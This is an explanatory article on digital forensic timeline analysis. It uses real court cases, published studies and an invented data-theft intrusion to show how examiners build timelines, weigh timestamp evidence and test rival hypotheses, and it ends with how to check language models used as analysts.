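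In one example, the examiner finds a program on a Windows machine that can forge timestamps in the standard-information set but not in the file-name set. For editing software, the standard-information set therefore scores 3 and the file-name set scores 1. If the created times in the two sets conflict, the examiner has a stated reason to give more weight to the file-name set, although the conflict could still have an innocent cause.

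The scores depend on the machine and its user. For a USB stick's connection to a home computer, the Windows event logs scored as the hardest of four sources to alter. On a company computer whose user is not an administrator, concern about tampering was much lower for all the sources scored. That lower concern would not be justified in the invented intrusion if the attacker had gained administrator rights.

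The framework makes an examiner's reasoning easier to check, but the scores are judgments, and nobody has yet shown that they predict real tampering. I would be especially wary of the fourth factor, because a careful attacker may remove the traces it relies on.

Consistent tampering is still difficult. *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering*, a study in which advanced university students tried to alter timestamps on a running system, links success to knowledge of the traces and to technical limits on changing them.

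Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on intrusion detectors that work from records of how processes, files and connections affect one another. In 28 of them, the designers trust the recorded evidence or the system that captures it, or declare tampering out of scope. None of the 38 specifies which conclusions would still hold if an attacker deleted, delayed or forged records. Trusting the record is a reasonable way to limit a research problem, but an investigator who relies on one of these detectors has to establish separately that the attacker could not alter its input.

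### The disputed search in the Karen Read trials

Experts can disagree by four hours about when something happened even when nobody disputes the clock or alleges a forged time. Karen Read stood trial twice in Massachusetts over the death of her boyfriend, the Boston police officer John O'Keefe. She and two other women, one of them Jennifer McCabe, found him in the snow outside a house at around 6 a.m. on January 29, 2022. Prosecutors accused Read of hitting him with her SUV and leaving him to die. According to Boston 25 News, the defense argued that he had died inside the house and someone had then dragged him outside.

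McCabe's iPhone contained a Google search for "hos long to die in cold". She testified that she made it after they found O'Keefe, because Read asked her to. Read denied asking. A report on the phone's data, produced with software from the forensics company Cellebrite, gave the time of the search as 2:27 a.m. If she searched then, she would seem to have known that O'Keefe was in danger hours before they found him. According to ABC News' *A murderous romance or a frame job?*, the defense suggested that she later deleted the search, and she denied ever making one at that hour.

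Richard Green, the defense's expert, testified at the first trial that the search happened "at or before 2:27 a.m." Boston.com's *Karen Read’s defense team called their first 3 witnesses Friday* (2024) reports that he based this on finding the search, in a deleted state, in a write-ahead log, where a database holds new data before adding them to its main file. When the prosecutor suggested that this might be the same search McCabe made at 6:24, Green replied that this did not fit the data on that phone with its exact version of iOS.

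Two prosecution experts, Jessica Hyde and Cellebrite's Ian Whiffin, testified that McCabe had opened the browser tab at 2:27 and used the same tab for the search about four hours later, and that the stored time did not change. Fox News reported that Hyde testified at the retrial that she could put the search at 6:24 with scientific certainty.

The field's name, "last viewed time", suggested the other reading, and Whiffin acknowledged that it was misleading. WHDH's *Jennifer McCabe set to retake the stand after off day* describes how he showed the retrial jury that the time did not change when he made further searches in the same tab.

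Whiffin's demonstration is strong evidence because it tests the point in dispute, and anyone with a suitable phone can repeat it. To answer Green's objection fully, the test phone would need the same version of iOS as McCabe's. The defense's argument that Green had used five different tools carries less weight. If all five read the same stored time, their agreement shows that they read it correctly, but not what the time meant. A timeline entry therefore needs to include the time, its source and what that time records.

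The first trial ended with a hung jury in July 2024. Before the retrial, the prosecution asked the judge to exclude Green's opinion on the search as baseless, while the defense argued that the experts agreed on the method and differed only in their conclusions. On June 18, 2025, the second jury acquitted Read of murder and convicted her only of driving under the influence. The jurors did not have to decide when McCabe made the search to reach that verdict, so it did not formally resolve the experts' disagreement.

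## Building and reading a timeline

Each timestamp dates only one trace. To find out what happened on the invented company's network, the examiner has to put thousands of traces from several machines in order, then work out which actions could have left them.

### What happened and what an examiner can infer

*SoK: Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) presents a model of event reconstruction, half of which concerns past events and half what an examiner can reconstruct of them.

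The period of interest, *T* = [start, end], is when the event under investigation took place. The event changes the systems it touches, for example by adding a log line or updating a file's timestamps. Unrelated activity, such as an antivirus scan, also leaves changes in the same period.

The post-event period, *Δ* = (end, preservation], runs from the end of the event until someone secures the data. Traces decay during this time as logs overwrite their oldest lines, clean-up tasks delete temporary files, and many programs rewrite their own traces each time they run. In the invented intrusion, the attacker finishes shortly after midnight and the examiner captures the server's memory at 9:40. The traces there have had more than nine hours to decay, and those on a laptop that the team images a week later have had much longer.

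To reconstruct an event, the examiner builds a timeline from whatever traces survive and uses it to infer what happened. Breitinger and colleagues call the actual event *E* and the inferred one *E′*. Different actions can leave the same traces, so there may be several candidates, *E′*₁ to *E′*ₖ, which the examiner has to test against each other.

The model is theoretical, but it helps investigators identify where uncertainty comes from. If an expected log line is missing, the server may never have written it, something may have overwritten it before the team arrived, or the timeline software may have been unable to read it. Breitinger and colleagues found little research on how to tell whether data are missing because of a system's settings, tampering or the passage of time.

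### An entry is not an event

A timeline entry has three parts, (*t*, *S*, *C*). The normalized timestamp *t* determines the entry's place in the timeline. The source *S* is the exact location the timestamp came from, and the context *C* is what the timestamp represents. For the attacker's archive, one entry would be:

- *t*: 23:52:08 UTC
- *S*: the archive's record in the server's Master File Table, the index that NTFS keeps of its files
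- *C*: the created time in the standard-information set

The entry shows only that a field called "created" holds the value 23:52:08. The examiner has to know how Windows fills in that field before inferring that someone created an archive at that time, or anything else. In the Karen Read trials, the experts agreed on the stored time but disagreed about its context.

Breitinger and colleagues want to reserve the word "event" for what an examiner infers. An event can be as broad or narrow as the question requires. Sending an email is one event, but so is each step, such as connecting to the mail server. Many practitioners use the word more loosely. *Pearls and pitfalls of timeline analysis*, a 2021 article by developers of the timeline software Plaso, calls timeline entries events.

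Software can easily hide the difference between an event and the data it might have left. A tool that prints "Google search" beside a time can lead the examiner to treat the search as a fact, when the tool has only found data that a search could have left.

The Plaso developers give the example of a Windows registry key that held a list of recently used picture files. Windows stores a single "last written" time for the whole key, but a timeline tool may print that time beside every item in the list. Windows rewrote this list at 13:52 on April 7, 2012, several days after the picture Schreckhorn.jpg was last used. An examiner reading the timeline could wrongly conclude that someone had used the picture at 13:52 that day.

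### Making a super-timeline

Timeline analysis is among the most common forensic techniques. In the *DFPulse 2024 Practitioner Survey* (Hargreaves et al., 2024), 98 of 122 practitioners (80.3%) reported using it often or almost always, and only keyword searching was more common. However, 75 of the respondents worked mainly for law enforcement or another government agency and only seven worked mainly in industry incident response, so the figure may not hold for incident response teams.

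Early timelines often covered only the file system. A super-timeline merges entries from many kinds of sources into one chronological list. *A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis* (Chabot, Bertaux and colleagues) traces the term to a 2010 paper by Kristinn Gudjonsson, who wrote log2timeline to produce such lists. Gudjonsson argued that altering timestamps could easily defeat a timeline built from few sources, and that adding more sources would limit the damage. Log2timeline is now part of Plaso, an open-source project. Examiners often load Plaso's output into Timesketch, an open-source program from Google for searching and labeling timelines.

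The software first parses the evidence. Each kind of source, such as a browser's history database, needs its own parser, which is code that finds the timestamps. Developers have to keep updating parsers because applications change their file formats. If a source has no parser, its entries will be missing from the timeline, and the examiner may not notice.

Next, the software normalizes the timestamps by converting them all to one format, usually in UTC. This can make a timestamp look more precise than it is. For example, FAT records only the date a file was last accessed, and a tool may turn that date into midnight exactly. An examiner who searches for activity around 14:37 that day will then miss a file opened at 14:37. The file may also seem to have been opened before it was created, which looks like tampering. Tools can also discard precision. The Plaso developers describe one that rounded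 times to whole seconds and merged three separate file activities into one. In 2021 they added an option that keeps each time closer to its original precision.

The software then merges the entries and sorts them by time. Chabot and colleagues list three ways sources can fail to match: they may use different formats, have different clocks or time zones, or describe the same event in different terms. For instance, a single visit to a web page can produce one entry from the browser's history and a rather different one from the web server's log, so an examiner who counts entries would count the visit twice.

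The merged list is usually far too long to read, so the examiner filters it by date, account, file name or type of source. Hiding entries is safer than deleting them. In one case that the Plaso developers describe, an attacker compromised a machine and someone later reinstalled its operating system. Only a few of the about 20 million entries in the timeline indicated when the compromise had happened. Those entries came from an NTFS change journal, a log of changes to files, which had survived in an old snapshot of the disk. The standard set of items for a targeted collection did not include that journal.

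Software can also group timeline entries. Breitinger and colleagues describe a 2012 program by Hargreaves and Patterson that looks for sets of entries matching a known pattern and combines each set into one event that a person can understand. It keeps the entries that support or contradict the match and flags expected entries that are missing. Someone has to write each pattern by hand. Heinzl and Nissl note that the program also assumes the examined machine's clock was correct.

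### The invented intrusion, entry by entry

The table below shows the invented company's filtered super-timeline. The examiner has already checked the clocks. All times are in UTC, which is also the company's local time.

| No. | Time | Source | What the timestamp records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tue 16:04:52 | Mail server log | Delivery to the employee of a message containing a link |
| 2 | Tue 16:21:37 | Browser history on the employee's laptop | Visit to the linked page, whose address imitates the company's login page |
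| 3 | Tue 23:41:10 | Remote-access log | Successful login to the employee's account from an unfamiliar outside address; the device assigns the internal address 10.8.0.23 |
| 4 | Tue 23:41:18 | File server audit log | Opening of a customer file over the network from 10.8.0.23 |
| 5 | Tue 23:44:50 | Microsoft 365 audit log | "FileAccessed" for a customer contract, by the employee's account, from the same outside address as entry 3 |
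| 6 | Tue 23:49:30 | File server security log | Remote-desktop logon by the employee's account from 10.8.0.23; session 5B07 |
| 7 | Tue 23:52:07 | File server audit log | Start of an archive program in session 5B07 |
| 8 | Tue 23:52:08 | File server's Master File Table | Created time of the archive |
| 9 | Tue 23:56:41 | File server's Master File Table | Modified time of the archive, 2.14 GB in size |
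| 10 | Tue 23:58:03 | Firewall log | Start of a connection from the file server to an outside computer |
| 11 | Wed 00:09:27 | Firewall log | End of that connection, after the server had sent 2.19 GB |
| 12 | Wed 00:11:55 | File server's change journal | Deletion of the archive |

On Wednesday morning, an administrator notices that an archive program ran on the file server, where nobody has a reason to use one. The examiner therefore starts from entry 7, the known-bad entry, and works outward.

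The examiner works backward by pivoting, or taking a value from one entry and searching every source for other entries that contain it. Entry 7 includes the logon session number 5B07. Windows assigns a number at each logon and attaches it to later actions, so a search for 5B07 finds the remote-desktop logon in entry 6. The number is useless on other machines, but entry 6 also contains the internal address 10.8.0.23. The remote-access log shows that the device assigned this address at 23:41:10 to whoever logged in as the employee (entry 3). Because the device reuses its addresses, the examiner checks that nobody else held this one between that time and the remote-desktop logon.

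The attacker entered the network at entry 3 but already had the password by then. The examiner searches for the employee's name and finds entries 1 and 2 in the mail log and on the laptop. The imitation login page is the likely source of the stolen password. Whether the employee or someone else was using the account that night is a separate question.

The entries after entry 7 show that the archive appears one second after the program starts and reaches its final size at 23:56:41. The examiner still has the archive's times and size because its record in the Master File Table survived the deletion. At 23:58:03, the server opens a connection to an outside computer, over which it sends slightly more data than the archive contained. The excess of 0.05 GB would be reasonable overhead for a network transfer. The connection was encrypted, so the firewall could not record what was sent.

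The search by account also finds entry 5, in a cloud service that the company uses alongside its own server. A search by session alone would have missed this second loss of data, because the cloud service has no record of session 5B07. Pivoting on several values is therefore worthwhile, even after one seems to explain everything.

The company's firewall timestamps also had to be normalized. They are one hour ahead of UTC, so the log records the start of the connection as 00:58:03. Without the conversion, the attacker would appear to have deleted the archive 46 minutes before sending it.

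The examiner left one nearby entry out of the table, a maintenance script that started at 23:52:00, seven seconds before the archive program. The script runs at that time every night, so its timing alone doesn't show that it caused the archive program to run. The Plaso developers warn against treating closeness in a timeline as causation. Checking the same hour on earlier nights is a quick way to catch this mistake.

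Several gaps remain, and the examiner should mark them on the timeline:

- Between 16:21 and 23:41 on Tuesday, no entry shows the password reaching the attacker. The browser history records a visit to the page but not what the employee typed there, and the password could have come from somewhere else.
- The server's audit log covers only the folder of customer records. If the attacker opened other files after entering the network, there may be no trace of it.
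- The firewall did not record which program or file was behind the connection. Only the timing and the size connect it to the archive.
- No entry records the end of session 5B07. The attacker may have removed it from the server's log, in which case the central log server might still have a copy.

### When the label misleads

Entry 5's label, "FileAccessed", looks harmless. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* defines "FileAccessed" as a user or system account accessing a file and "FileDownloaded" as a user downloading a document. An examiner checking what the attacker took from the company's cloud storage might search for "FileDownloaded", find nothing, and report that the attacker only looked at files.

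That conclusion could be badly wrong. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes an extortion group that used scripts to copy files from its victims' Microsoft 365 storage. Some of the scripts requested files much as a web browser does, and the service often recorded the copying as "FileAccessed", so security teams that watched only for downloads could miss it.

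Other fields in the same record may give a better indication. In the cases that Larsen and colleagues investigated, the field for the requesting software often contained the name of a scripting tool. They also advise checking whether more files were accessed in a short time than a person could browse. If entry 5 were the first of 312 such records in four minutes, all from a scripting tool, the employee could hardly have opened the contracts by hand.

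Not every "FileAccessed" record indicates theft, either. Microsoft explains that its own software produces these records when it applies an organization's retention rules, with "app@sharepoint" in the user field instead of a person's name. According to Microsoft, the record indicates that a request caused the file or a thumbnail of it to be read, but it doesn't reliably show what the user intended. For the 312 contracts, the examiner can report that a script using the employee's account requested the files and the service read them. The label alone does not establish that the attacker kept a copy.

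The number of records can also be misleading. After the service logs a "FileAccessed" record, it does not log another for the same user and file for five minutes. If the employee had opened a contract at 23:43 and the attacker's script had fetched it at 23:45, the log would contain only the first access.

Labels also change. *Microsoft Changes Name of File Deleted Audit Event* (Redmond, 2023) reported that Microsoft 365 had begun to log document deletions as "FileRecycled" instead of "FileDeleted". An old search for "FileDeleted" would still run without an error but could miss all the new deletions. The examiner needs the definitions that applied on the date of the incident and should save a copy with the evidence. The records also expire, by default after 180 days in Microsoft's standard audit service.

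### Following influence instead of time

A timeline shows which events happened close together in time, but an examiner usually wants to know which events led to others. A provenance graph is a more direct way to find out. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each arrow means that one node could have influenced another. An arrow runs from a file to a process that reads it, and from a process to a file it writes to.

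BackTracker, which two researchers at the University of Michigan presented in 2003, builds such a graph backward from an effect. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, while the computer is running. After an intrusion, the investigator chooses a suspicious file or process and a time by which it was already suspicious. The program then reads its log from the latest event to the earliest. For an arrow from *a* to *b* at time *t*, it adds *a* to the graph if *b* is already there and

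*t* ≤ *limit(b)*.

It then sets *limit(a)* to *t*, because nothing that happened to *a* after that moment could have affected *b* through this arrow.

On the invented file server, a tool of this kind could start from the archive at 23:56:41. It would add the archive program, which wrote the file, and the customer records that the program had read. It would then add the command window that started the program at 23:52:07, and then the remote-desktop connection from 10.8.0.23. If the command window had read another file at 23:54, the tool would ignore that, because the archive program was already running by then. Even if the nightly maintenance script ran at about the same time, the tool would add it to the graph only if it had influenced one of these objects.

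BackTracker's developers tested it on computers they had deliberately left open to attack. One day's log from one of them contained about 155,000 objects and 1.2 million events. Working back from an altered login program, BackTracker reduced these to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, which was still too many to read. Further filters cut the graph to 24 objects and 28 events. The filtered graph showed that the attacker had entered through the web server and downloaded a malicious program. One of the developers later found the program and ran it out of curiosity, which altered the login program.

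Some of BackTracker's filters were risky because they left out files that an attack could in principle pass through. Almost every login session reads and writes these files, which include the history of typed commands, and the developers excluded them because they linked everyone's sessions together. BackTracker also has to be running before the attack, and an attacker who takes control of the operating system's kernel can act without leaving a trace in BackTracker's log.

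### Dependency explosion

The greater difficulty is that an arrow shows only possible influence. A web browser may run all day and read from hundreds of connections. When it writes a file, any of those connections could be the source, so the graph links the file to all of them. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an attack on a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails over 29 minutes. One email linked to a malicious page that delivered a trojan (a harmful program disguised as a harmless one) to the computer. A graph built from the ordinary audit log linked the Firefox browser to 225 connections, only one of which had delivered the trojan.

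Firefox queues file writes and carries them out later, so 21 harmless connections had been active between the visit to the malicious page and the writing of the file. The connection closest in time to the file's appearance went to Google, and choosing it would have given the wrong answer. Anyone reading a super-timeline of the same half hour could easily make this mistake.

Lee and colleagues proposed dividing a long-running process into smaller units. Most such programs repeat a loop in which they wait for a request and then handle it. Each pass through the loop can become its own point in the graph, with arrows only to what that pass used. The researchers examined 94 long-running programs, from web servers to text editors, and found this loop structure in every one. Their tool, BEEP, modifies a program so that it logs the start and end of each unit and any data that one unit passes to another.

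In the Firefox example, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 arrows to 23 and identified both the email and the malicious page. An earlier method, which divided a process at each new read from the network, left 145 arrows and lost the connection to the email. Across three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were about 41 times smaller on average than those from the standard log. It slowed programs by less than 1.4% and increased log size by about 12%.

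These are good results, but they come from attacks the researchers staged themselves. BEEP also finds a program's loops from practice runs, so it can miss behavior those runs did not include. Above all, someone has to modify every relevant program before the intrusion, and few companies will have done so. Other researchers have tried ranking the arrows instead. DepImpact, a 2022 system included in Heinzl and Nissl's audit, weights them partly by time. The Firefox case suggests some caution about relying on time, since the nearest connection was harmless.

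The invented file server has the same problem because its file-sharing service is one long-running process that handles requests from every employee. A graph built from ordinary records would link the attacker's connection in entry 4 to every file the service wrote for anyone afterward. For that entry, the internal address in the audit log is more useful than the graph.

A provenance graph also normally covers only one machine. An examiner can extend it across a network connection only if both computers logged the connection in records the examiner can match. The invented company had no such records for the employee's laptop or the remote-access device, so the examiner can use a graph only for the steps on the file server and has to link the earlier steps by account name, internal address and time.

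## From timeline to conclusion

Genuine records can support a false conclusion. *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) describes a harassment case in which a Unix server's login records suggested that the main suspect was logged in during one of the acts. The records showed a session lasting 5 days, 16 hours and 44 minutes because the server had failed to record the suspect's logout. A second log, which listed the programs each account had run, had no entries for the suspect's account at the time in question. Only one other login session had been active then, and it pointed to someone else.

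The login records were consistent both with the suspect working on the server and with the suspect having left days earlier. The examiner could distinguish the two possibilities only by asking what other traces each would have left.

### Testing rival explanations

In the lecture *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) sets out this reasoning in seven stages. The examiner makes initial observations, lists plausible hypotheses and ranks them. The examiner then predicts what traces each hypothesis would have left if it were true, looks for them, judges how well the results fit each hypothesis, and reports the outcome.

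In the invented intrusion, the firewall recorded 2.19 GB leaving the file server just before midnight, but it did not record which file was sent. The examiner has at least three hypotheses to test.

| Hypothesis | What the examiner should find if it is true | What the examiner finds |
|---|---|---|
| The connection carried the attacker's archive | The connection starts after the archive is complete and carries slightly more data than the archive holds | Both are true |
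| The connection was a routine backup | A backup schedule, and similar connections on earlier nights | No schedule, and no earlier connection to that address in 90 days of firewall logs |
| The attacker sent other files, and the archive never left | Other files of about the same total size, opened shortly before | Unknown, because the audit log covers only the customer records |

The backup hypothesis failed its test. The third hypothesis remains possible, although it requires a coincidence of size. There may be other hypotheses the examiner has not considered, since someone who knows little about a system will think of fewer alternatives, as Breitinger and colleagues point out. If nobody knows whether an action could have produced a trace, the examiner can perform the action on a test machine and check whether the trace appears.

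Reports often skip these steps by presenting an interpretation as an observation. Casey cites a report stating that a location record placed the defendant's iPhone at the murder scene at the time of the killing. The record gave a point two doors from the scene with an uncertainty of 43 meters, which covered both the scene and the buildings around it. Entry and exit times in such records also lag the real ones by about three minutes to an hour. A phone that was in a neighboring house somewhat earlier might have left the same record.

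### No evidence of theft and evidence of no theft

After a break-in, a company may announce that it has found no evidence of data theft. That statement would be true even if the company had kept no logs. Casey cites a similar example from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator. An examiner lists the tools used and then writes that there were no communications between Mr X and Mr Z, but the examiner knows only that those tools and procedures found none.

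A company has evidence that nobody took the data only if its records would have shown a theft. The records have to cover every route out of the network, including cloud services and removable drives, for the whole time the attacker had access. They should show how much data went where and be stored where the attacker couldn't edit them. The company also needs to know how many records are missing.

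NetFlow logs, which routers produce, meet some of these needs. Each record gives the two addresses, the duration and the amount of data. The router numbers the messages it sends to the logging computer, so a gap in the numbers reveals a loss. At Yale University in April 2002, Casey found that the logging computer received 199,830 records in 15 minutes at five in the morning and lost none. In the 15 minutes from 18:30, it received 206,760 and lost 179,520, or about 46%, because a device that limited network traffic was throttling the log messages by mistake. Anyone who used the log for that period to rule out a theft would have been missing nearly half the records.

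Even a complete log of traffic volumes can rule out only large transfers. It could show that nobody sent a 2 GB archive through the firewall, but a list of 500 customers might be small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary web traffic.

### Casey's certainty scale

Examiners also need a way to express how good their evidence is. Casey proposed a seven-level scale in 2002, now known as the C-Scale.

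| Level | Label in 2002 | Evidence | Casey's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Erroneous or incorrect | Contradicts known facts | Suspicious shortcuts on a suspect's computer, which a website had created through a browser flaw |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | Is highly questionable | A log with missing entries or signs of tampering |
| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | Comes from one source without protection against tampering | Email headers with no other support |
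| C3 | Possible | Is harder to tamper with, but is too thin for a firm conclusion or has unexplained inconsistencies | An intrusion from one country, then a connection from another |
| C4 | Probable | Has protection against tampering, or comes from several independent sources without it that agree | Two kinds of log that link a defaced website to one apartment |
| C5 | Almost certain | Comes from several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties | Network address, account and telephone records that lead to a suspect's home, plus live monitoring of criminal traffic from it |
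| C6 | Certain | Is tamper-proof and unquestionable | None existed in 2002 |

The level depends on the circumstances. A cryptographically signed log entry would normally rate C4, but it falls to C1 if there are signs that someone compromised the log. In a 1995 murder case, the suspect's alibi relied largely on the time a network device was last configured. The device took its time from a computer that the suspect controlled and investigators had not seized. Casey rates the time C2, since it was easy to falsify but showed no sign of tampering.

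On the invented file server, the archive's recorded size on its own would rate about C2, because an attacker with administrator rights could have altered it. The log from the firewall, a separate machine, is consistent with that size, which raises the rating to C4.

In 2002 Casey applied the levels to data, not conclusions, since people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data. In the 2025 lecture, the levels describe how well the observations fit a particular hypothesis, so the same traces can now rate C4 for one explanation and C1 for another. This suits hypothesis testing better, but the levels still depend heavily on how hard the evidence is to fake, and a log that nobody could have faked may fit two explanations equally well.

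### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses. For evidence *E*, a hypothesis *H* and an alternative *A*, it is

*P(E | H)* / *P(E | A)*,

where *P(E | H)* is the probability of finding the evidence if *H* is true. In the invented intrusion, *E* might be that the file server had never before connected to that outside address. Suppose the examiner would expect this in 90% of cases if the connection was a theft and in 10% of cases if it was ordinary business. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the evidence is nine times as probable under theft.

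It does not follow that theft is nine times as probable as ordinary business. That also depends on the odds before anyone considered this evidence:

odds afterward = likelihood ratio × odds before.

If the other evidence had made ordinary business three times as probable as theft, the odds of theft would rise from 1:3 to 3:1. People often confuse the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Casey calls this mistake transposing the conditional and warns examiners against it.

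The ratio also shows how strongly a missing trace counts as evidence. Suppose the company's logs would catch 95% of thefts of this size, and they contain no trace of one. The probability of finding no trace is 5% if there was a theft and close to 100% if there was none, which gives a ratio of about 20 in favor of no theft. If the logs would catch only 10% of thefts, the ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the missing trace is almost no evidence that there was no theft.

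An examiner can multiply the ratios for two traces only if, under each hypothesis, finding one does not make the other more likely. An unfamiliar address and an unfamiliar country would usually fail this condition, because a new address abroad produces both.

However, nobody knows what the 90% and 10% figures should be. The researcher Graeme Horsman argued in 2020 that examiners should stop trying to quantify uncertainty in digital evidence. He pointed to the lack of statistics from past cases, and thought that numbers based on an examiner's own views would be arbitrary and could mislead a court.

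Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, reply that probability does not require such statistics. It measures how uncertain a person is, even about a single event that will never recur, and every field of forensic science faces the same problem. In their view, Horsman mistook people's difficulty in applying formal methods for a fault in the methods. They also object to his alternative, a scale of verbal descriptors, because it requires the expert to state an opinion directly on whether a hypothesis is true. The labels "probable" and "almost certain" in Casey's 2002 scale seem open to the same objection.

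The reply establishes that an examiner may use a personal probability, but the number the examiner chooses can still be unreliable. One safeguard is to vary the number and see how much the ratio changes. With 70% and 30% in place of 90% and 10%, the ratio drops from 9 to about 2.3, and a report that gave only the 9 would overstate what the examiner knew. The examiner can also measure some of the numbers, for example by using the company's firewall logs to find how often its servers send large amounts of data to new addresses for ordinary reasons.

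Practitioners can use both approaches together. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, combine the C-Scale with Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating odds shown above. Casey notes that numbers are more precise but that judges and other non-specialists understand words better.

### What the examiner already believes

Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested whether background information changes what examiners find. They gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same scenario, a leak of confidential information, and the same evidence file, which resembled the contents of an ordinary work computer. Bastian reports in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that the participants worked alone and came from eight countries, including Norway, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

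Only the background information varied between groups. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. Another learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, a weaker hint of guilt. A third received information suggesting innocence, and a control group received only the scenario. Sunde and Dror counted how many of 11 chosen traces, none of them complex, each examiner reported.

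Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that no examiner found all 11 traces and 26% found four or fewer. The innocence group found the fewest traces and the wage-dispute group the most. The confession group's results differed very little from the control group's, so stronger suggestions of guilt did not simply lead to more findings.

Examiners with identical information also disagreed with one another. Sunde and Dror measured agreement on a scale where 0.80 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The groups that agreed most on which traces they had observed scored only 0.51 (confession) and 0.44 (innocence). Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and on the final conclusions.

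Each group had about 13 people, so the estimated differences between groups are imprecise. The low agreement should worry an investigator more, because it appeared within every group and does not depend on comparing them. If one examiner in the invented case reports no sign of a second stolen account, a colleague might well find evidence of one in the same image.

The usual remedy is to control what examiners learn and when. *Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded*, which *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes, has experts form an opinion from the evidence itself before they receive any other relevant information. They never receive irrelevant information. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* defines the difference using the likelihood ratio. Context *C* is irrelevant if it changes neither probability:

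*P(E | H, C)* = *P(E | H)* and *P(E | A, C)* = *P(E | A)*.

Suppose the invented company had switched to a new backup provider that week. The examiner needs to know about the switch because it makes a connection to a new address far more probable under the innocent explanation. A manager's belief that the employee holds a grudge doesn't change how probable the connection is under either explanation, so the examiner should not be told about it. Keeping such beliefs from the examiner is harder in a small response team, where the person who examines the disk has often sat in the meetings about whom to suspect.

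### When the software is wrong

*Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), NIST's review of the field's scientific basis, concludes that the examination of digital evidence "rests on a firm foundation based in computer science". This does not contradict Sunde and Dror, because the NIST team assessed whether the techniques are valid, not how well examiners use them or manage bias.

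NIST based its conclusion about software on tests of more than 250 widely used forensic tools, most of which did their job with only minor anomalies. The worst failure came in 2003, when one configuration of a disk-copying program called SafeBack copied only 2,097,270 of a drive's 17,921,835 sectors, about 12%, but reported success. The tests also showed that text searches often miss words stored in certain encodings, so a search without results is weak evidence that a word is absent.

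Lyle and colleagues advise against summarizing such problems as an error rate. A rate suits random errors, but a software fault tends to cause errors only under a particular obscure condition, and then every time. They recommend working out how each tool can fail, whether by missing data, reporting it inaccurately, or presenting it in a way that people misunderstand. One kind of inaccuracy is a wrong association, such as attaching one web page's visit count to a different page.

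This happened in the Florida trial of Casey Anthony, whom a jury acquitted in July 2011 of murdering her daughter Caylee. Investigators had recovered a deleted Firefox history file from her computer, in a format called Mork that Firefox's own developers found very hard to read correctly. According to Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*, the sheriff's office produced one report with a program called NetAnalysis in August 2008 and another with a program called CacheBack in December 2009. The first showed one visit to a page about chloroform, and the second showed 84. Prosecutors used the 84 visits to argue that the killing was planned.

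The maker of NetAnalysis later obtained the file and decoded the two records by hand. Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011) goes through them field by field:

- The record for the social network MySpace has a last visit at 15:16:13 and a visit count of 84.
- The record for the chloroform page has a last visit at 15:16:34 and no visit count. Firefox writes a count only from the second visit onward, so there was one visit.
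- The chloroform page's first and last visits have the same time, which confirms this.
- The page that led to it was a Google search for "how to make chloroform".

CacheBack had assigned MySpace's time and visit count to the chloroform page and had not recovered the MySpace record. It had produced nothing from the file at first, and its developer had revised the program over a few nights to read it.

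Digital Detective had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone with the file can repeat the steps. CacheBack's designer, John Bradley, also came to accept that there had been one visit. According to the ABA Journal's *Expert*, Bradley said that he told the prosecutor and the police about the correction and that the jurors never heard of it. However, the defense had pointed out the discrepancy to the jurors during the trial.

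Press reports often described the number as 84 searches, which would have been wrong even if CacheBack had read the file correctly, because the field counts visits to a page. Running a second program was good practice and showed that the results differed, but someone had to open the record to find out which program was right.

### Language models as analysts

Automated analysis is older than language models. Du, Anda and colleagues (2020) reviewed programs that each learned one narrow task in *Exploring the State of the Art and the Future Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. One program identified the type of a file from a fragment with 70.9% average accuracy. Another predicted which user of a shared computer had owned a recovered file. On most of the drives tested, it was right in 66% to almost 100% of cases, but it failed completely where the users' habits were indistinguishable. These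 figures predate current language models and don't indicate how well one would read a timeline.

A language model can do a much broader task, such as turning 20,000 timeline entries into a written account of an intrusion. It can also suggest explanations that a tired examiner has overlooked. Breitinger and colleagues see three problems: the same input can produce different answers, people outside the developer may not know what data the model was trained on, and the output may include invented findings. They cite work from 2023, and developers have since replaced those models. Current models may invent findings much less often, but an examiner still has to check the findings in the case at hand.

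NIST's distinction between random and systematic errors helps in planning a test. If a model gives different answers to the same question, a team can run it 20 times and count the failures. Repetition will not reveal a systematic error, such as reading the firewall's local time as UTC on every run, so the team needs evidence whose correct interpretation it already knows. For its tests of search tools, NIST planted the word "DireWolf" 15 times in a set of files, each time followed by a unique number, so that testers could see which instances a tool had missed. A team could similarly plant events in a constructed timeline, then count how many the model finds, misses and invents. The score would apply to that version of the model and that kind of case.

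In a real investigation, the examiner traces each finding back to its source, as Digital Detective did with the Firefox file. Suppose a model summarizes the invented timeline by writing that the attacker uploaded the 2.14 GB archive at 23:58. The examiner asks for the entries behind that sentence, opens the original firewall log and Master File Table record, and compares the values. The times and sizes are right, but the firewall recorded no file name. "Uploaded the archive" is therefore an inference, and the report should present it as one and note that the attacker may have sent other files. The model's explanation of how it reached the finding cannot replace these records, and courts have further requirements for machine output.

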